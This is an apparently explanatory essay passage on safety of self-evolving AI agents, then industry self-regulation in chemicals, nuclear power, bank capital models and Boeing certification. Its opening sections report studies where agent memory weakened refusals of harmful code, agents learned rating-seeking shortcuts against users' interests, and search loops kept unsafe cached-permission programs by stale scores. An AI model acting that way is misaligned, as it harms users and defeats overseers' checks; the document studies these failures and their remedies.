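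A full permission check used 12 units, while looking up an access token's version number used 1. Some edited programs therefore stored the result of a full check and ran another only when the version number changed. For ten requests under an unchanged permission, this reduces the total from 120 units to 22. The shortcut was valid under the original rules, and the programs passed every test.

The researchers then introduced permissions that depended on someone else's grant. Withdrawing that grant cancelled the permission but did not change the token's version number. A program with a stored approval kept using it, while the original program, which ran the full check every time, remained correct.

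Zhang and colleagues followed 48 editing histories, using an open-source search system called OpenEvolve and selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine. New tests revealed unsafe programs at once, but the search procedures kept ranking programs by their old scores. In 22 of the histories, the old scores kept an unsafe program in first place until the last of 100 edits, even though each of those archives contained a correct alternative.

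In one history, a program from the third edit had an old score of about 0.108 but scored zero under the new tests. Although the archive already contained correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits, the procedure kept choosing the third. When the researchers refreshed the scores, the procedure switched to the thirteenth before the language model wrote any more code.

All 22 unsafe programs came from histories edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, and none from those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pattern reversed in a separate test with a real permission engine, so these results don't show that either model is generally safer.

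The remedy, called current validation, is to rerun the current tests on stored programs before choosing one to run. This gave a correct program in all 48 histories on the main tests. On new combinations of events, 6 of the 48 programs were still unsafe, compared with 24 using the old scores, so the method depends on how good the tests are. It also matters which program gets tested. In a related experiment with 72 histories, testing only the program that the language model would edit next left 22 unsafe programs in use, while testing the program about to run left none.

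When the current program and every proposed replacement fail, many loops keep running the current program even though it has just tested as unsafe. In all 14 such cases that Zhang and colleagues examined, keeping the current program was unsafe and restoring the original was safe. Their more general solution is validated rollback, which returns to an earlier version that passes the current tests and pauses if there is none. Passing the old tests is not enough, because 20 of the 72 programs that had most recently passed the complete old tests were unsafe under the new rules.

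How quickly an agent recovers also depends on which program it edits. Of 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after language models edited the failed code for six rounds. When the models instead worked from the original correct program, only 1 remained unsafe.

These protections still allowed useful savings. In a separate experiment without a rule change, the researchers compared methods across 288 matched cases. Cost-cutting with partial tests for the first three rounds saved 60.9% on average, but only 193 of the 288 final programs were correct. With validated rollback, all 288 were correct and the saving was 43.5%. Running the full tests from the start gave almost the same result, 43.4%. In the 72-history experiment, where the rules changed, programs chosen by current validation saved 36.4%.

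These savings exclude the cost of testing. When each version handled only one batch of work before the next edit, testing cost more than the edits saved. At 100 batches per version, the total cost under validated rollback, including tests, was about 65% of the original program's.

Zhang and colleagues assumed a correct original program, a complete statement of the new rules and a reliable test. Real services may have none of these when a rule changes. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends permissions that expire after a set time, which would limit how long a stale approval can do damage. It lists withdrawing permissions when their dependencies change as an unsolved problem. The failures may also be less common in other settings. When Zhang and colleagues let agents revise their own working notes for simulated airline and retail conversations, unauthorised actions did not clearly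 become more frequent.

### Memories that weaken refusals

An agent's behaviour can become less safe even if its rules, code and permissions stay the same, because it also learns from what it stores in memory. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful behaviour. The researchers tested for it in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. Over three rounds of ordinary software repairs, the agent summarised its past attempts as strategies for future work. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with those strategies in its instructions.

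The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that led to successful harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded on about a quarter of the requests, so the fall in refusals overstates the increase in working harmful code. Still, nobody had attacked the agent or asked it to relax its standards, and its underlying model had not changed.

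An agent can also learn from its memory to pursue good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. After seeing that refunds went with good ratings, a customer service agent might offer a refund nobody had requested. In a medical case, an agent offered reassurance and deep breathing to a person who had been shot. Leading models of 2025 chose a shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. The researchers designed the histories to make the shortcuts tempting, so this rate doesn't predict how often agents would take them in normal use.

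A larger comparison, *SEABench* (2026), found a smaller but still substantial decline in safety. Agents that had learned from experience produced safety failures in 32% of attempts (1,105 of 3,435), compared with 24% (833 of 3,435) for the same agents without that learning. Both rates are high partly because the benchmark searched for situations likely to cause trouble. The experienced agents also completed more tasks (47.2% compared with 35.7%), so a gate that counted only completed tasks would have favoured the less safe agents.

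Freezing the safety text would not have prevented the fall in refusals, because the strategies were new text added alongside the existing instructions. Developers would have to rerun refusal tests whenever the memory changes, just as current validation reruns permission tests when the rules change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly argues for tracking an influence as an agent stores and reuses it, since a check on a single answer can miss its later effects. It is unknown whether an agent could do all this without people. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) finds evidence of declining safety in every route to self-modification it examines, and leaves open whether a loop can stay safe when no human influences its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

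## Industry self-regulation: the chemical and nuclear industries

Safeguards cost companies money too, and a company that drops one may go years without an accident. Even so, two American industries began writing and policing their own safety rules after disasters damaged public trust in them. Chemical manufacturers let each firm set its own targets and grade its own progress, while nuclear utilities sent inspectors into one another's plants and compared the grades. Researchers have found no sign that the chemical programme reduced its members' pollution, although it may have reduced their accidents. The nuclear programme has a much better reputation, but outsiders can check far less of its record.

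### Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that only people living near chemical plants distinguished one chemical company from another.

The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a firm could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices.

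Each firm graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled a firm for breaking the codes. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm was like a learning system that sets its own limit and measures its own compliance.

### Did members clean up faster?

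King and Lenox could check the results because US law requires larger plants to report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

The researchers gave more weight to chemicals that trigger emergency action at smaller spills. The threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

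By this measure, member firms improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was about a ninth of the typical variation in firms' yearly improvement. It was statistically significant when King and Lenox compared different firms, but not when they compared each firm with itself over time. The second comparison is a weak test because it depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

Comparing the years before and after the programme began gives clearer evidence because it includes all the members. After 1990, non-members' yearly cut in toxicity-weighted emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by only about 2. This difference was significant by both methods. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing public attention to them. They also warn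 that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

### Why poor performers join

A voluntary programme can suffer from adverse selection, meaning that it attracts the firms its organisers least want. Firms with bad records gain more from a respectable badge than firms with good records, because the badge makes the two groups look alike. The badge may also help a firm with a bad record argue after an accident that it followed accepted practice.

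As expected, King and Lenox found that in 1990 members emitted more than other firms of the same size and type, and tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry. Firms that joined later were also dirtier than those that stayed out, although dirty firms did not rush to join. Members did not improve faster than non-members, which counts against the innocent explanation that poor performers joined because they had the most to learn from the association's workshops.

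Once a firm has joined, it can adopt the codes on paper and skip the expensive work, a problem economists call moral hazard. The firm keeps the savings, but *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the whole industry often bears the cost of failure. An association could deter this with penalties, but antitrust law often restricts how far competitors may punish one another.

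### Pollution, accidents and outside auditors

Later researchers had better ways to separate the effect of membership from the traits of the firms that join. For each plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used conditions at the firm's other plants to help predict whether the firm was a member. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, but would not directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread between a firm's plants.

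A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership in the chemical industry's self-regulation programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. That would cancel about four years of the average plant's pollution reductions. The size of the effect is uncertain, since an earlier working paper version of the study found no average effect in most tests and an increase of 7% to 9% in several. Neither version found an average reduction.

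The same researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, but even that implies savings of $180 million a year. The result may differ from the one for pollution because an explosion destroys the firm's own property and makes the news, while legal emissions cost the firm little.

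The industry replied to King and Lenox that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association also made independent certification compulsory from 2005. Firms still choose their own goals under this system. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that accredited auditors visit a firm's headquarters and plants and check that it has procedures for setting and reviewing those goals.

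The published version of their study (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. One reason may be that the programme had less to add as government rules expanded. Those rules covered 75% of its original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

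Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that the federal workplace safety agency carried out fewer planned inspections of the programme's members, and possibly more lenient ones. If membership reduced accidents, some of this relief was reasonable. But membership also attracts poor performers, so it is a risky basis for inspecting firms less often.

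### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led a presidential commission to recommend that the nuclear industry "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. The most detailed description of its methods is in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), in which the national commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill considered whether oil companies should copy INPO.

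At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they examined maintenance, training and how the operators handled simulated emergencies.

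INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives in private and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. The utilities' shared insurance company also charged lower premiums for top-rated sites. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight or risk losing its insurance.

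The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, has no legal power over utilities, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO inspectors reported pervasive problems from December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. The utility's response did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the utility's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The episode gave INPO credibility, but it also shows that peer pressure worked slowly on a utility that resisted change, even with a regulator's support.

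In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) presents the nuclear industry's transformation as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the executives' belief that a disaster at one plant would badly damage them all. The oil spill commission also credits INPO with helping to improve safety, and reports fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold reduction in what it calls collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s.

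These trends cannot show how much INPO contributed. All the utilities belonged to it, so there were no non-members for comparison, and the government tightened its rules at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes the stronger safety culture to protest movements, new regulations and tougher enforcement. In the chemical industry, by contrast, King and Lenox could use public emissions data to compare members with non-members. Without the data and the non-members, the programme's weak results might never have been discovered.

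### The cost of secrecy

INPO does not publish its evaluations. In 1991, it told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that publicity would make utilities less candid and lead them to aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. This is a serious argument because inspectors depend on employees to tell them about problems that have not yet caused an accident.

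In *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC's resident inspectors had to read the evaluations, but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. But in 1982, the NRC had reduced a series of special team inspections from 10 a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. These were a small addition to about 6,000 routine inspections a year, but one of their purposes had been to judge how effective INPO was.

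GAO also found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC issued about 180 notices in that time. Utilities had to report the events publicly, so much of the factual information was available, but the public did not learn that the NRC considered the problems relevant to other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

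Stronger criticism came from Public Citizen, an anti-nuclear campaign group that obtained confidential INPO reports from 1992 and 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group found that the NRC's public reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO had identified, and 13 of the 35 in operator training and qualification. The NRC replied that INPO looks at many matters beyond safety, which would explain part of the gap, though poor training is hard to dismiss as unrelated to safety. Nobody could independently confirm that the leaked reports were authentic. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also objected that INPO may not be impartial because the industry pays for it.

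### What separates the two industries

King and Lenox drew on Rees's work to explain why self-regulation seemed to succeed in the nuclear industry but not in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Four conditions come up repeatedly in this literature.

| Condition | Chemical manufacturers | Nuclear utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Shared exposure to one member's accident | Yes, across about 160 members and many other firms | Yes, across 26 utilities |
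| Measurable performance | Public emissions data, but no required level | Confidential grades from peer inspections |
| Credible penalties | Threat of expulsion, never carried out | Low grades before peers, higher premiums, lost jobs |
| Regulator able to step in | Enforced its own laws, not the codes | Could close a plant and knew of INPO's findings |

Shared exposure is clearly not enough, since Bhopal damaged the whole chemical industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) found that one chemical firm's accident harmed other firms more after a major crisis, and less after the industry formed its new institution. So members seem to have gained some protection for their reputations without cutting pollution faster. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by influencing opinion, whereas a fishing community that depletes its waters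 has no such option.

The number of firms matters as well. Suppose a safety improvement costs one firm $1 million and adds $10 million to the value of the industry's reputation, shared equally among its firms. One of 160 chemical companies would gain $62,500, and one of 26 utilities about $385,000. The utility has a stronger reason to act, but it would still lose money without a further reward or penalty.

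Good measurement seems to help only when someone acts on it. The chemical industry had the advantage of public data, but Responsible Care did not turn those data into a standard that members had to meet, and the auditors who arrived in 2005 checked procedures instead of results. INPO's inspectors judged how well a plant ran, and its grades had consequences.

The evidence for penalties is suggestive but mixed. Both industries used peer pressure. Executives of leading chemical firms pressed laggards at industry meetings, but they had only the laggards' own assessments to go on, whereas nuclear executives heard grades from inspectors. The fall in chemical accidents counts against the idea that self-regulation always needs formal sanctions, although accidents are expensive for firms even without them.

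Peach Bottom is the best evidence that a regulator matters, because the plant closed on the NRC's order. Chemical firms had regulators too, but those regulators had no authority over the programme's codes. The oil spill commission also describes a case from coal-fired power, in which electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash and the federal environmental agency stepped back from regulating it. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash slurry. Dams can also fail under strict regulation, so the spill is only weak evidence that a regulator matters.

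These two cases cannot show which condition made the difference, because the nuclear industry had stronger penalties, closer inspection and a more powerful regulator, as well as fewer firms, more uniform technology and less competition. The chemical industry's introduction of auditors comes closest to testing one condition separately, and it suggests that independent checks of procedures achieve little when firms still choose their own goals.

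The oil spill commission recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling, but expected difficulties because oil companies guard their technology from one another. It also insisted that the new body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry and had a record of opposing safety reforms. Responsible Care lacked this independence, since the association that ran it was formed to protect chemical firms from regulation.

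## Banks that calculate their own capital requirements

Bank regulators have powers that the chemical and nuclear industries' own bodies lacked. They decide how much capital, or shareholders' money, a bank must have behind its loans, and they can restrict or close a bank that has too little. But under rules that many countries introduced from 2007, the largest banks estimate the risk of their loans themselves, and a lower estimate reduces the capital they need. Several studies have found that these estimates were too low, especially at banks that were short of capital.

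### A charge on risk

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put into the business or left in it. It absorbs losses before depositors, other lenders or taxpayers have to. Banks usually prefer to borrow, partly because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout keep their borrowing cheap, so regulators set a minimum. In its basic form, the rule is:

required capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

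A €1 million loan with a risk weight of 100% requires €80,000 of capital, and one with a weight of 50% requires €40,000. If capital costs the bank 6 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the requirement acts as an annual charge of €4,800 on the first loan and €2,400 on the second. The risk weight therefore sets the size of the charge, much as the penalty weight λ sets the size of the penalty in safety training.

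A bank that halves the risk weight on its loans can also lend twice as much. With €8 million of capital, it can lend €100 million at a weight of 100% and €200 million at a weight of 50%. An 8% loss on the loans would wipe out its capital in the first case, and a 4% loss would do so in the second. The extra lending is reasonable if the loans are half as risky, but dangerous if only the reported risk has fallen.

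The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed the first version of this rule in 1988. It gave ordinary company loans a weight of 100%, which encouraged banks to choose riskier borrowers, who paid more interest but required no more capital. Basel II, published in 2004, let banks with approved models use an "internal ratings-based" approach. Under this approach, a formula sets the risk weight, based mainly on the bank's own estimate of the probability that the borrower will default within a year. In an advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default. According to Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements*, nearly all banks find such models too expensive and use standard weights, but the largest have their own models.

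Regulators kept control of the formula and the 8% minimum capital ratio but let banks measure the risks themselves. The formula turns those measurements into risk weights, so a bank can lower its own penalty, the capital it must hold, by reporting less risk.

### Supervised self-regulation

Basel II is a large-scale case of meta-regulation. It resembles enforced self-regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under their scheme, each firm writes rules to suit its own business, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. The firm's compliance staff check that it follows the approved rules, and the state can punish the firm for breaking them. Ayres and Braithwaite expected such rules to fit firms better and adapt faster than uniform ones, but recognised that firms might write rules that were easy to evade.

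Coglianese and Mendelson explain that meta-regulation is appealing because a firm usually knows more than its regulator about its own risks. But the firm needs a reason to use that knowledge for the public's benefit. In *The Open Corporation* (2002), Christine Parker argues that regulators should examine how well a company regulates itself, and that companies should open this process to the people it affects.

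Basel II followed part of this design. In Germany, a bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before the supervisor would approve it, and had to check it against actual defaults every year. But Basel II largely lacked punishment. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) points out that the rules specified no penalty for a credit model that performed badly. Basel II also lacked Parker's outside scrutiny, because banks report their estimates for individual borrowers to supervisors in confidence.

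### German loans under two systems

Germany's gradual transition to Basel II let researchers test whether the incentive affected the estimates. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 45 banks that adopted internal models, out of 1,603 in their data. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's capital requirements could depend on its own estimates for some loans but not for others. The bank reported default probabilities for both groups. Some companies had loans from two of these banks, one loan under each system, so both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default within a year.

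For the same company in the same year, estimates of the probability of default were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital requirements than where they did not. At the median estimate of 0.38%, an unsecured €1 million loan required €51,900 of capital. If that estimate was 29% too low, the loan should have required about €60,900.

The estimates looked worse when compared with actual defaults from 2008 to 2012. Behn and colleagues sorted the model-based loans into four equal groups by reported probability of default.

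| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate divided by reported | Capital per €100 lent, using reported risk | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the requirement on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. About 70% of the shortfall came from the loans that banks had rated safest.

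A recession can make honest estimates too low, but the gap between the two systems persisted through the recovery. Banks with less capital also reported lower default probabilities for the same company than banks with more capital did. And banks charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

The understatement arose mainly in new loans. By 2009, the shortfall in estimates was 0.8 percentage points larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Estimates for existing customers did not change significantly after the switch, so a supervisor who watched for sudden cuts would have missed the problem.

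Among the main studies, this is the strongest evidence of gaming, although Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. A bank can lower an estimate by leaving out an unfavourable judgement of a company's management. Selection may also have contributed. If several banks assess a company honestly, the most optimistic one is likely to offer the best terms and win the loan, so its new loans will tend to be riskier than its model predicts. However, this explanation doesn't fit well with the higher interest rates.

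### American banks and the same borrower

Plosser and Santos compared the risk estimates that different banks reported for the same large loans. They measured each estimate against the median among the loan's lenders, using data on 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with lower capital ratios tended to report lower probabilities of default. The gap between low-capital and high-capital banks was as large as 1 percentage point, enough to raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by up to a third.

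The link with capital remained after Plosser and Santos controlled for lasting differences between banks, such as how cautious their managers are. It was concentrated in loans to private companies, where banks have more room for judgement. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates on their loans, as if the banks had left out information they used for pricing. This points to gaming more than honest optimism. But Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with those of other banks, not with later defaults, so their results can't show whose estimates were right.

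Banks also often disagree honestly about risk. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks gave widely different risk estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link part of the disagreement between lenders to their credit models.

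Under the Basel formula, required capital rises fastest at low probabilities of default, so a small reduction in the estimated probability saves the most capital there. Behn and colleagues therefore expected the most understatement on the safest-looking loans, and found it. Plosser and Santos reasoned from the same curve that banks need bigger reductions on risky loans to save the same amount, and found more bias on those. If the same incentive can explain both patterns, neither by itself is good evidence that banks understate risk to save capital.

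### Trading losses

Trading losses appear the next day, whereas a loan may take years to go bad. Banks report a value-at-risk for their trading, a loss they expect to exceed on only one day in 100. With 63 trading days in a quarter, losses should exceed an accurate model's value-at-risk 0.63 times per quarter on average.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly records from large American, Canadian and European banks, covering 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches per quarter overall, but the average rose from 0.09 before the financial crisis to 1.52 in 2007–2009. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, after controls for market-wide shocks and lasting differences between banks.

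Some of this could be honest error, if the crisis hit the same banks' capital and models together. To separate honest error from deliberate under-reporting, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge, but once it has crossed that threshold, it has less to lose from another breach. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Model quality is unlikely to change so sharply between four breaches and five. The crisis probably caused many honest errors, but deliberate under-reporting explains this jump better.

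A bank can also under-report its risk without entering a false number, by choosing models that give lower estimates. Each choice may be defensible by itself. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that reported trading risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the price history, and that banks with low equity chose less conservative methods.

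### Lower risk weights after approval

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) is the widest of these studies, covering 115 banks in 21 countries. Approval to use internal models lowered the average risk weight from about 51.5% to 48.6%. That was enough to raise the average bank's capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

Regulators had intended some reduction as a reward for better risk management, so Mariathasan and Merrouche tested whether it came from safer lending, more accurate measurement, honest modelling errors or manipulation. The reduction was concentrated among weakly capitalised banks. It was smaller in countries with stronger external audits, and larger where the supervisor had many such banks to oversee. Among banks that failed or needed a rescue, reported risk rose beforehand at those that had not adopted internal models,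 but fell at weakly capitalised banks that had.

These patterns suggest manipulation, but the study can't rule out safer lending. Controlling for the type of loan left only 148 observations, and the average effect remained statistically significant only when the researchers dropped their controls for the year. Their test for honest error was also ambiguous. Weakly capitalised banks did not have more bad loans after approval, which could mean either that their models were good or that they were slow to classify loans as bad.

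### Why regulators still use the models

None of these studies shows that crude categories measure risk better. In the German data, approved models were better than models awaiting approval at distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2020), in *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, also found that capital ratios based on Basel II risk weights predicted bank failures in the 2007–2010 crisis better than a plain ratio of capital to assets when the risk of a crisis was low, but worse when it was high.

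A model can rank loans well by risk and still underestimate the risk of all of them. The speed robot's faulty sensor, which read half the true cost, would also rank speeds correctly. A bank can use the ranking to decide whom to lend to, but how much capital it needs depends on the level of risk.

### Back-testing and benchmarks

Back-testing compares a model's predictions with what happened. In these studies, the basic capital charge for trading was the reported value-at-risk times a multiplier that depended on back-testing. The multiplier was 3 if losses exceeded the reported value-at-risk on up to four days in a year, and it rose in steps to 4 for ten or more days. If the true value-at-risk is €100 million, an honest bank is charged €300 million. At the highest multiplier, a bank that reports €75 million is also charged €300 million, but one that reports €50 million is charged only €200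 million. The multiplier alone therefore can't deter a large understatement, and the supervisor has to be ready to reject the model.

The higher charge also comes after the bank has benefited from the lower one, perhaps at a time when it can raise capital more easily. Sizova found that penalties made banks only slightly more likely to switch to models with higher capital requirements, and that the new models performed worse. Supervisors still enforce the rule. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that JP Morgan had to hold billions of dollars more after breaches during the market turmoil of spring 2025. Supervisors can impose this penalty without proving intent, so it also falls on honest banks in unusual markets.

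Back-testing works less well for loans because defaults are rare. Suppose a bank reports a default probability of 0.06% for 200 companies when the true rate is 0.53%, as in the safest German group. If defaults are independent, then in about one year out of three no company will default. German supervisors also had hundreds of models to check, examined them one at a time and did not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues could not tell whether the supervisors were outmatched or captured by the banks.

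Supervisors can get more information by comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrowers. The US programme that supplied the loan data for Plosser and Santos has collected such estimates since 2009, partly for this purpose. A bank whose estimates are far below the others' has to explain why. But the comparison won't reveal an error that all the banks share, and Plosser and Santos warn that banks may start reporting what they expect the others to report.

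### Limits on inputs and the output floor

Regulators can also limit how much a bank gains from a low risk estimate. Average risk weights at Europe's 50 largest banking groups fell between 2008 and 2014 even though credit risk was rising in most countries, according to VoxEU. In 2016, the Basel Committee proposed abolishing internal models for some kinds of loan, including those to financial institutions. The final reforms of 2017 were milder, letting banks keep estimating default probabilities for large companies and financial institutions, but not the losses that would follow a default.

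The reforms also set a minimum default probability of 0.05% for company loans. This would have had little effect on the safest German group, whose average reported probability was already 0.06%.

The output floor is a much stronger limit. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets with its own models and again with standard weights, and must use at least 72.5% of the standard total. Suppose all of a bank's loans have a standard weight of 100%, but its models give them about 24%, as in the safest German group. The floor raises the required capital per €100 lent from €1.90 to €5.80, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied. A regulator can apply the floor without deciding whether a bank was honest in making a low estimate.

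The floor has two drawbacks. It applies to the bank's total, so a bank can still have very low estimates on some loans if the weights on others are high enough. And once a bank is at the floor, replacing a risky borrower with a safer one in the same standard category no longer reduces its requirement, which is part of the problem that Basel II was meant to solve.

Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes the implementation of these reforms as fragmented. In the EU, the floor took effect in January 2025 at 50% and is due by law to reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, however, banks calculating the floor may use a weight of 65% instead of 100% for companies without an external credit rating, if the banks' own models put the probability of default at 0.5% or less. With the lower weight, the full floor in the German example would require only about €3.80 per €100, and it would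 depend partly on the estimates it is supposed to limit. The UK regulator has scheduled the start for January 2027 and the full floor for 2030.

The United States already had a stricter backstop. Its largest banks must meet minimum capital ratios under standard risk weights as well as under their own models, so a low risk estimate can't reduce their required capital below the standard minimum. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) explains that three federal agencies proposed new capital rules in March 2026 and withdrew a disputed plan from 2023. According to The News International's *US banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026), large banks were making their final case for changes in June while the Federal Reserve reviewed the rules. The rules were still proposals in July.

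In the United States, the Federal Reserve also runs an annual stress test, which uses its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. The results affect how much capital those banks need. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalised changes to make the test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. Greater transparency will help banks find mistakes in the Federal Reserve's models, but it may also help them choose assets whose risks the models underestimate.

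## Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates more than bank supervisors do, who approve a bank's risk model and then rely on the numbers it produces. The FAA lets employees of the aircraft manufacturer decide on its behalf whether most parts of a new design meet the safety rules. American airlines had an excellent safety record under this arrangement, but in October 2018 and March 2019 two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed abroad, killing 346 people. Investigators agree that the same flight-control software contributed to both crashes and that the FAA had not properly understood it, but they disagree about why.

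### Why the FAA delegates

An aircraft needs a type certificate, which approves its design, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft matches that design and is safe to fly. The law lets the FAA delegate work on both.

The most detailed account of the system is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The FAA has delegated certification work to manufacturers for more than 50 years because it has too few engineers to check everything and a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Regulators in other countries do the same. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The safety record seemed to justify this, since US airlines operated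 more than 10 million flights a year between 2010 and 2018 and had one passenger death in that period.

The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. But it often learns from the manufacturer what is new, and the manufacturer can save time and money by describing a system as familiar.

A reform in 2005 also changed who chose the delegated staff. Previously, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, it authorised the company, which then appointed and managed its own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 60 representatives. Boeing managers also acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to limit the number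 of enquiries the specialists received.

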